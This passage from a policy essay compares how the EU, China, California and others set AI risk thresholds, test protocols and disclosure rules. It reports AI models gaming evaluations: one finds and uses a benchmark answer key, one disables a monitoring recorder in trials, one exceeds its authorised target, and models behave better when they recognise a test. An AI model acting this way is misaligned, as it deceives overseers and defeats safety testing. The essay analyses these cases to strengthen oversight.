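Human reviewers check a sample of the answers for the 31 risks, and the provider also runs a technical check with tools such as keyword filters. The result must be at least 90% in both checks. The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. The questions it covers include some on Chinese history, beliefs and customs.

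A fixed pass mark makes the decision easy to predict. A model with 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 passes, and one with 899 fails. But the standard does not require a margin to allow for chance. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89%, just below the required 90%, would still pass in about one sample in six.

The pass mark also treats all 31 risks as equally serious. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that gave prohibited answers to all 25 would lose about 2.5 percentage points and could pass easily if it did well on the rest.

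Under the 2024 document, a provider that missed a requirement could describe what it had tried and how it planned to comply later, and the overall conclusion would be that it had partially met the requirements. The 2025 standard's assessment methods are stricter on paper, because missing any mandatory result in the output tests makes that part non-compliant. A note in the standard's English translation, published by Georgetown University's CSET, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

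### Safe by comparison with an older model

The EU Code also lets developers skip some of the work if a new model is no more dangerous than an older one that counts as safe. Samwald and colleagues call the new model "similarly safe or safer" and the older one a "safe reference model". The comparison is separate for each risk, so a model might qualify with respect to biological weapons but not hacking.

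The older model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. A model released after that can serve if it has been through the full assessment, its risks were acceptable and the AI Office has received the report. In both cases, there must be no reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable, and the developer must know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards.

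The new model has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk. It must have no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make it materially riskier. The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

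If a model qualifies, its developer does not need to obtain an independent outside evaluation for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model for monitoring after release. A score of 40% on a hacking benchmark can therefore have different consequences for two companies. It supports an exemption for a company whose reference model scored 41%, but rules one out for a company whose reference model scored 30%.

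This is a legal version of judging a model by the risk it adds, usually compared with the developer's older model. Developers mostly can't use rivals' models as references because they rarely know enough about them, so they mostly can't argue that a model is safe because competitors already sell something equally dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies do measure risk relative to competitors in their own frameworks, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

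The Code uses a different baseline for security. A developer does not have to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one that is already free.

The Code's rule for similarly safe models has two weak points. Models from before July 2025 can serve as references even if they never went through the Code's assessment. The Code also allows minor increases in capability and does not require a developer to keep the same reference model, so small increases could add up over successive models. Requiring comparison with a fixed reference would prevent this.

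A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence gives reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped, because the newer model's scores no longer justify an exemption even though they have not changed.

### Who should set the level

The best argument for letting developers set thresholds is speed. Developers are usually the first to know what their models can do, and a company can revise a tier as soon as a test becomes too easy or researchers discover a new danger. Official thresholds tend to change less often. For example, China's pass marks for model outputs were the same in the 2025 standard as in the 2024 document, although providers must update their question banks every month.

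The drawback is that one score can mean different things within a single regime. Two developers might run the same hacking test in the same way and find that both models succeed in 30% of attempts. One developer's framework might prohibit release above 20%, and the other's above 50%. In California, the first developer would then break the law by releasing its model and the second would not, even though both models pose the same danger to the public. The same could happen in the EU if the AI Office accepted both developers' justifications.

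California's approach also gives developers a reason to be vague. A company that publishes a precise limit risks a penalty of up to $1 million each time it violates that limit, while a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. The companies wrote these documents before most of the new laws took effect, so legal pressure may still improve them. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54% overall, three times the median, which suggests that more precise commitments are feasible.

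The EU Code deals with part of this problem by requiring measurable tiers and a justification that the AI Office can examine. But a tier can be measurable and still be too high. Carey, whom Ansari cites, criticises the AI Act for leaving critical decisions about what counts as a risk to private companies.

Fixed official numbers would not entirely solve the problem either. In China, every provider has to reach 90%, but each can build its own question bank. Although the standard requires a minimum number of questions on each risk, one provider's questions may still be much easier than another's.

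Thresholds now combine two decisions that would be better divided between developers and regulators. Developers are well placed to propose which capabilities to measure and which scores should count as warnings. They have a much weaker claim to decide how much danger other people should bear, since they profit from the release and most of the harm would fall on others. Regulators could set a minimum level of safety, let developers be stricter, and require them to show how their tiers meet the minimum. But a common limit of 20% would still not hold developers to the same standard if one gave its model a single try at each task and another allowed ten.

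## Test protocols: why the same model gets different scores

Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5% of its attempts. With a single try, it has a 5% chance of success. With ten independent tries, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the legal limit is 20%, the model is well below it under the first protocol and at twice the limit under the second. Both figures are correct. The first is closer to the risk from a casual user who tries once and gives up, and the second to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. (Across a set of different tasks, extra tries usually help less than this, because a model that lacks some necessary skill will fail the same task every time.)

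A score can also depend on which version of the model testers choose, whether its safeguards are on, what tools and how much computing power it gets, what language the test is in, who grades the answers, and how far the testers can look inside the model.

### One model at 100% and at 70.3%

The clearest recent case of one model getting different scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games in which a model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The benchmark doesn't measure danger, but exploring an unfamiliar computer network probably takes some of the same skills. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on one setup and 70.3% on another, according to the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the benchmark (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

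The setups differ in the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous version of the model, describes both harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's own reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. If a model in the standard harness works out why a door opened but doesn't write it down, it may have to work it out again.

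The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, showed an even larger gap in September. ARC Prize tested it with several settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much computing the model spends on thinking:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising effort from medium to maximum added 24 percentage points in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. The effect of one protocol choice can therefore depend on another, and a tester who varies them one at a time may miss this. In the standard harness, maximum effort also cost less than medium, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model needed fewer moves.

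The harness also changes how different companies' models compare. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. It trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 2.5 points with adapters and by 20.5 points on the standard harness. By Faisal's figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

OpenAI had a reasonable case against treating the standard score as the true one. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, retain its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved anything beyond the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. Its overall score rose to 38.3%, above Claude Opus 5's record of 30.2%.

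François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, largely accepted the argument, The Decoder reported. He considered such settings fair if they were general-purpose, available to every API customer, and not developed for the benchmark. He acknowledged a "potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. Readers don't always get that context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the September model, says near the top that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score".

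Two scores on the same benchmark can come from different tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a much smaller open model that scored 75.56 on a public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in a nine-hour run on one graphics card. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but the two systems played different sets of games, so the scores don't show which is better.

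### Versions, safeguards, tools, wording and graders

Two versions of a model can share a name but score differently on the same test. In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version. That version completed one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An authority that relied on the launch version's results would have concluded that Mythos Preview could not complete the second network.

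The number of attempts also affects the result. If the newer version's true success rate on the second network was 30%, a single attempt would have failed 70% of the time, and AISI would then probably have listed the network as still unsolved. Ten attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 97% of the time.

Safeguards also change what a score describes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that cyber evaluations normally run without the protections that released models carry. This suits capability testing, because it shows what an attacker could get from the model after bypassing the safeguards, but it doesn't show what ordinary customers can get. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6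 Astra never did. To learn how often GPT-5.6 Sol would have done this when customers used it, a regulator would need the same test with the safeguards on.

Tools are part of the protocol too, and testers sometimes have to change them for reasons unrelated to measurement. UK AISI used to give models internet access in cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In some runs, agents used that access to act against real systems and people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded by tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring, and reassessing how it designs its tests. These changes were sensible, but a model tested after them may score lower than an equally capable model tested before.

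Small changes in wording can affect scores as much as tools do. AISI found that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points on its scale depending on whether users phrased their message as a question. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that behaviour can depend heavily on context even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Translation changes the wording much more, so testers can't assume that a refusal rate measured in English holds in Telugu.

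Finally, the score depends on how the grader decides which answers count as successful or harmful. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are truly harmful. One grader catches 60% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags about 40 answers and reports a rate of 4%. A more sensitive grader catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 95 and reports 9.5%. If the limit were 5%, the same answers would pass with the first grader and fail with the second. Graders are often models themselves, so updating the grader can change the score even if the tested model stays the same.

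### How deeply outside testers can look

Outside evaluators often can't choose the best protocol because the developer decides what they can access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time. It then combines these into three levels and matches each to a phrase in the EU Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access.

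| Level | What evaluators get | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access: they send prompts and read the outputs, with minimal information about the model | "Best practice" | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access: they also see some internals, with substantial information | "State of the art" | Models with significant jumps in capability |
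| AL3 | White-box access: they can examine the model fully and fine-tune it, with comprehensive information | "More innovative" processes | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Black-box testing can still help evaluators tell a refusal from a lack of ability if the developer gives them a version that never refuses or shows them the model's written reasoning. With grey-box access, evaluators may also see the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. If a model gives no harmful answers in 50 trials, those probabilities can help show whether it came close to giving one. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that the developer trained the model not to display.

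More access should therefore reduce false negatives, where testers miss a real capability. Charnock and colleagues argue that it can also reduce false positives, because evaluators with more time and context can rerun a suspicious test and find a mundane explanation. The drawbacks are mostly security risks. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model or study its filters learn things that would help an attacker, and output probabilities can reveal details of the model's design to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and other methods used in other industries.

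Charnock and colleagues' mapping to the Code is their interpretation, not an official one, and they expect the standards to shift. If AL1 counts as "best practice" under this mapping, a developer could describe access as appropriate when evaluators saw only prompts and answers and knew little about the model. Evaluators also often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the research group Apollo got less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A clean result from a few days of black-box testing is weaker evidence than one from a month with full access, even if both summaries read "no dangerous capability found".

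### Institutes that test together

One remedy for this variation is for several institutes to test the same models and find out where their methods differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States; China is not a member.

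The network has run three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, testers from the United States, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented answers to questions about a supplied text. The second used two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, to compare safeguards in ten languages. It also compared automated graders with human reviewers. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the automated graders still needed human checks. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Because testing agents was so new, it concentrated more on problems of method than on the models' scores.

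UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members agreed on when they met in San Diego later that year. They agreed that testers should state an evaluation's purpose before designing it. Testers should also explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report estimates of uncertainty, check records of what the model did for signs that something went wrong, and consider different languages and cultures. The elicitation should match the purpose, which may be to measure the model's best possible performance or its performance in expected everyday use.

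Two institutes could follow all of these principles and still report 100% and 70.3% for the same model, because the network agreed that testers should explain their settings but not that they should use the same ones. It left open which measures should take priority when money and time are short, whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm, and how much detail testers can publish without helping someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Members also agreed that institutes should test whole AI systems as well as models, but they did not agree on how to do it. The ARC-AGI-3 results show why this question is hard to postpone, since the harness is part of the system, not the model.

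### When a model recognises the test

Testers can record all the choices described so far, but they don't control whether a model detects that it is being tested. Some models do, and they may behave differently as a result.

In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that behaves well in one may do so because it would behave well anywhere, or because it suspects it is being watched.

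Other measurements give much lower numbers, partly because they count different things. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 and had a judge score each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the model's internal sense of being in a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relates that Anthropic reported a rate of about 29% for the older Mythos Preview, counting transcripts in which the model privately considered the possibility of a test. Recognition rates therefore also depend on protocol, because a model may say that it suspects a test, think so without saying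 it, or act on the suspicion, and each has its own rate.

None of these rates shows how much the suspicion changes behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic's reporting gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would have otherwise, in which case the 96% would be harmless.

There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo altered models' reasoning about whether they were being tested. Covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and rarer when they introduced it. A model that recognises a test may therefore look safer than it is.

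A model can also spoil a capability test by recognizing it. On BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. The test therefore overstated the ability it was meant to measure, or at least measured a different one.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to express the problem. Let P_T be the rate of a behaviour in situations that look like tests, and P_D the rate in situations that look like ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

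ED = P_T − P_D

In a hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and a developer wants to claim that it does so in at most 10% of real use. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points (ED = −0.20), the estimated rate in real use is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, or 25%, so the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it.

When an evaluation combines results from different situations into one score, running more trials doesn't show how a model behaves in each. One model might misbehave in every situation that looks like a test and never in ordinary ones, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If the evaluation mixes the two kinds of situation equally, both models score 50%. Testers can tell them apart only by scoring each kind of situation separately.

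A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens some conclusions more than others. The model that disabled its recorder in 3 of 50 trials can do so under those conditions, whatever it suspected. The developer can conclude that it does so about 6% of the time in real use only by knowing roughly how much its behaviour differs between tests and real use. A claim that the rate in real use is below some limit is the least reliable, because a model would have reason to hide deception in a test.

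The proposal's weak point is P_D. Testers need situations that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use, and a model that is good at spotting tests may spot these too. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that sometimes nobody can estimate the differential, because the auditor lacks access or the task exists only as a test, and they would label such claims "undetermined". That is honest, but a regulator who must decide on a release still needs a default, and claims about the most severe behaviours may usually be undetermined.

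According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in tests that followed up on its conduct during AISI's cyber evaluation, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the tests.

Models can also be wrong about whether they are being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that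 misbehaves only when it believes nothing is real will still do harm when it is mistaken.

### What each regime requires of a protocol

Of the main regimes, the EU's covers test methods in the most detail. Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, with results that are reproducible, do not come from a flaw in the test, and hold outside it. Elicitation must be at least "state-of-the-art". Developers must match both the effort that relevant attackers could make and the way people are likely to use the model, including the tools and software around it. The appendix mentions larger computing budgets, better prompts and fine-tuning as ways to do this. Developers must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose. For most risks, the appendix treats at least 20 business days as adequate time for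 testing, several times what AISI and Apollo had for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If ARC-AGI-3 tested a dangerous capability, these rules would favour the 100% score for GPT-6.2 Astra. Any customer can switch on the settings that produced that score, so they are part of the expected use. A developer could still report the 70.3% score, but could hardly present it as the most the model can do.

What counts as "state-of-the-art" also changes over time. Before July 2026, a developer might reasonably have tested GPT-5.6 Sol without retaining its reasoning. After OpenAI published the effect of retaining it, that test became much harder to defend. An old result can therefore lose legal value even if nobody finds an error in it. The appendix doesn't specify tasks, numbers of attempts or graders, so two developers who follow it won't necessarily get comparable scores.

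California's SB 53, like the New York and Illinois laws, lets the developer choose the test protocol. A large developer must explain how its framework takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, but it could probably base its assessment on the 70.3% score alone if its framework didn't promise stronger elicitation. The main legal limit is the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which a developer could violate if it knew of the higher score and didn't disclose it.

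China prescribes more about how to calculate scores and less about how to draw out a model's capabilities. Its question banks and pass marks apply to a model's answers, not to what an agent could do with tools and hours of computing time, so the choice between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses would not affect whether a service passes.

Federal guidance in the United States is voluntary. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, published draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft covers choosing an objective and a suitable benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Like the network's principles, these practices would make it easier to see why two scores differ, but they don't require testers to use the same settings.

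### Fixed or flexible protocols

A fixed protocol appeals to regulators because every model is tested on the same tasks under the same conditions, so their scores can be compared. It also prevents developers from trying several setups and reporting the most favorable result, and it takes less work to check.

Fixed tests go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum with the provider adapter. Once that happens, a test can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Developers can also train for a test they know. ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden so that models can't memorise them, which helps, but developers can still practise on similar games. China's monthly updates to question banks keep tests current but make this month's 92% hard to compare with last month's.

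A fixed harness can also be unfair, because it may suit one company's models better than another's. No choice of harness is neutral when models rely on different ways of storing their work. The larger concern for safety is that a fixed harness underestimates what a model can do. If attackers can use the adapter, a limit based only on the score from the fixed harness does not protect against them.

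Flexible protocols avoid this by letting testers try whatever works, but the score then also depends on the testers' skill and budget. A developer with little interest in finding a dangerous capability may not look very hard, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or too little effort in testing.

Regulators would do best to require both kinds of protocol. A fixed test, partly hidden and regularly replaced, is better for comparing models or tracking one over time, while best-effort elicitation is better for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level. For that decision, regulators should compare the legal threshold with the highest score that a realistic attacker or user could obtain. ARC Prize already publishes scores from both harnesses side by side, with the cost of each.

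The EU's exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than an older one could be misapplied if regulators don't distinguish between scores from different test setups. Suppose a developer's old model scored 60% on a hacking benchmark with an adapter, and its new model scores 55% in a standard harness. The new model looks safer, so the developer might claim the exemption, even though the model might have scored 90% with the adapter.

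## Who runs the test and who sees the result

When test setups give different scores, the developer usually chooses between them and sees the scores first. Suppose a model's true success rate at an attack task is 6%. A batch of 50 trials has about a 4.5% chance of no successes. If the developer runs five batches, the chance that at least one has no successes rises to about 21%, and the developer could report only that batch without stating a false number.

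A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the tester could run several batches and report the best one. A safer model with a success rate of 0.1% would produce a clean batch 95% of the time. If the tester ran one batch, a result of 0 successes in 50 multiplies the odds that the model is the safer one, rather than the 6% model, by about 21. If the tester could pick the best of five batches, the same result multiplies those odds by only about 5. The published result is "0 of 50" in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know how the tester chose the batch can't tell how strong the evidence is.

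### Developers, outside evaluators and auditors

All the binding regimes rely heavily on developers' own tests. Developers are well placed to run them because they have the model months before release, when it is still easy to change, and they can test versions without safeguards, which they might not want to give to anyone else. But they lose money if the result delays a release.

Outside evaluators have less at stake in the result than the developer does, but they are not fully independent. They need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and they often need its money. An evaluator known for unwelcome findings may not get the next contract.

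Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate its model in addition to testing it internally. This duty doesn't apply if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", or if the developer searched early and still couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A developer that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it chooses how much to allow.

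Illinois requires an outside audit, although it is often described as requiring outside testing. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, bars financial ties between the auditor and the developer, and forbids payment that depends on the findings. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls.

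Nothing in that list requires the auditor to run a test. If a developer's framework calls for 50 trials with a recorder, the auditor can check that the developer ran them and published an honest summary, but doesn't have to find out whether 500 trials, or a better-designed trap, would have produced a worse result. The engrossed text supports a narrower reading than Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations" and could give the impression of a technical test.

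California and New York require neither an audit nor an outside test. A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses third parties, and its transparency report must state how far they were involved in assessing the model. A developer could meet the reporting duty by stating that no outside evaluators took part. An earlier version of California's bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the legislative record reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). New York also dropped an audit requirement from its final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

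### Government testing in the United States

Government testers don't sell the model, and they may know things about attackers that companies don't. But in the United States, they depend on developers for access, and the public knows little about how they test.

The main tester is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI. It tests models from five large developers under voluntary agreements.

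Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 added voluntary government previews of new models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. A company can therefore truthfully say the government reviewed its model, but this does not mean the government approved it.

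The order called for a testing framework, which the administration finished by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

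Outsiders who haven't seen the framework can't interpret even a leaked result. If officials raised no objection after finding that a model disabled a recorder in 3 of 50 trials, they might have judged the rate acceptable, or the framework might not cover that behaviour.

CAISSI's independence has also come into question. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

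In November, the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the agency's article as carried by ABC News, also says that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Critics told the agency that findings might be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

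Neither report gives an example of an altered finding, and both rely on unnamed officials for their descriptions of the new reporting lines. The stronger reason for concern is that the centre no longer publishes its findings, so outside researchers can't compare them with their own and would have little chance of noticing if the centre became more lenient.

Money limits the centre too. Its allocation of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would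 protect the centre's findings from political pressure only if it also settled who can edit or withhold them.

### One result, several readers

Suppose the model that disabled its recorder in 3 of 50 trials belongs to a large developer that has signed the EU Code and is about to release the model in Europe and California.

In the EU, the result goes into a Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office. The report must explain how the developer assessed each systemic risk and why it judged the risk acceptable, including its safety margin. It also includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests, and any reports from outside evaluators or an explanation of why there are none. An official could therefore see the 3 in 50 result, ask how the trap worked and question the safety margin.

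The European public gets much less. Developers publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive details. The summary must describe the results at a high level, so "the model occasionally interfered with monitoring in artificial settings" might be enough. The Code requires no public summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

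California has developers meet most of its requirements through a public document. By the time a developer releases a model, it must have published a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It can do this in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. State officials don't automatically receive a fuller version, so they may know no more about a released model than any other reader of the company's website.

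The developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The New York State Senate's text, which resembles California's law on this point, requires the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. Readers can therefore see that something is missing. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

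But a developer that writes a short summary may not need to redact anything. The summary could say "Our tests found no behaviour that changed our risk assessment", which leaves out the 3 trials with no visible redaction to show that something is missing. The main legal limit is the ban on materially misleading statements, but only someone who knew the full result could see that the sentence was misleading.

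Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries on internal use every three months. If the company used the model to write company software before release, and its assessment of that use included the recorder trials, the office could learn of the trials this way before the public did. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters' copy of the law's official digest.

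If CAISI had run the same 50 trials, the developer and some federal officials would presumably know the result, and nobody else would have a right to see it. Results from voluntary testing can still be made public. The UK's institute also depends on developers' cooperation, and it published its results for Claude Mythos Preview.

### What readers can infer from silence

If a developer publishes nothing about a danger, the reader has to consider whether it would have published a bad result. Suppose 100 developers each test a model's hacking ability, and 20 get an alarming result while 80 get a reassuring one. The table shows what a reader could infer from silence under three rules, using invented but plausible publication rates.

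| Rule on publication | Alarming results published | Reassuring results published | Models with no published result | Share of those with an alarming result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for alarming results | 18 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 82 | 2% |
| Voluntary | 4 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 36 | 44% |
| Forbidden | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 100 | 20% |

When developers are required to publish, the absence of a published result is a good sign, provided most of them comply. It is a bad sign when publication is voluntary, because developers with good results have usually announced them. If publication is forbidden, readers learn nothing about a particular model from the absence of a result, and their estimate stays at the initial 20%.

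When companies can choose whether to publish a result, silence can lead readers to assume the worst, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981. The company with the best result publishes it to stand out. The company with the next best result then publishes too, so that nobody mistakes it for one of the rest. This continues until only the company with the worst result has a reason to stay silent. For this to happen, readers must know that every company has a result, publication must cost nothing, and companies must be unable to lie.

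AI testing rarely meets the first condition. Suppose there are 64 more models that nobody has tested, and a fifth of them would have given an alarming result. Their developers have no results to disclose, so the voluntary case now has 100 models without a disclosed result, and about 29 of them have or would have an alarming one. A developer's silence is now a weaker warning, and a developer that suspects bad news has a reason not to test. A rule that requires developers to disclose which tests they ran would therefore be useful even if it let them withhold the scores.

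Real regimes mix these cases. California requires large developers to summarise both good and bad results, but only from assessments under their own frameworks. If a transparency report doesn't mention biological weapons, the framework may not have called for a test of that risk, the summary may have been too general to mention it, or the developer may have broken the law. A reader can check the first explanation by reading the framework, which is also public.

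In the EU, a missing public summary could mean that the model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, or that its developer didn't consider publication necessary. The public can't tell which, but the AI Office can from the Model Report.

CAISSI's silence is closest to the last row of the table. The centre stopped publishing altogether, so the lack of a report on one model is no evidence about that model. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre stopped, which is a reasonable question, but the answer would concern the centre's policy more than any single test.

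### When a developer must report an incident

The documents described so far follow a schedule or a product launch. Incident rules instead set reporting deadlines that run from an event. The table gives the deadlines for a first report.

| Regime | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days | AI Office |
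| EU Code | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| California | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

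In all three states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

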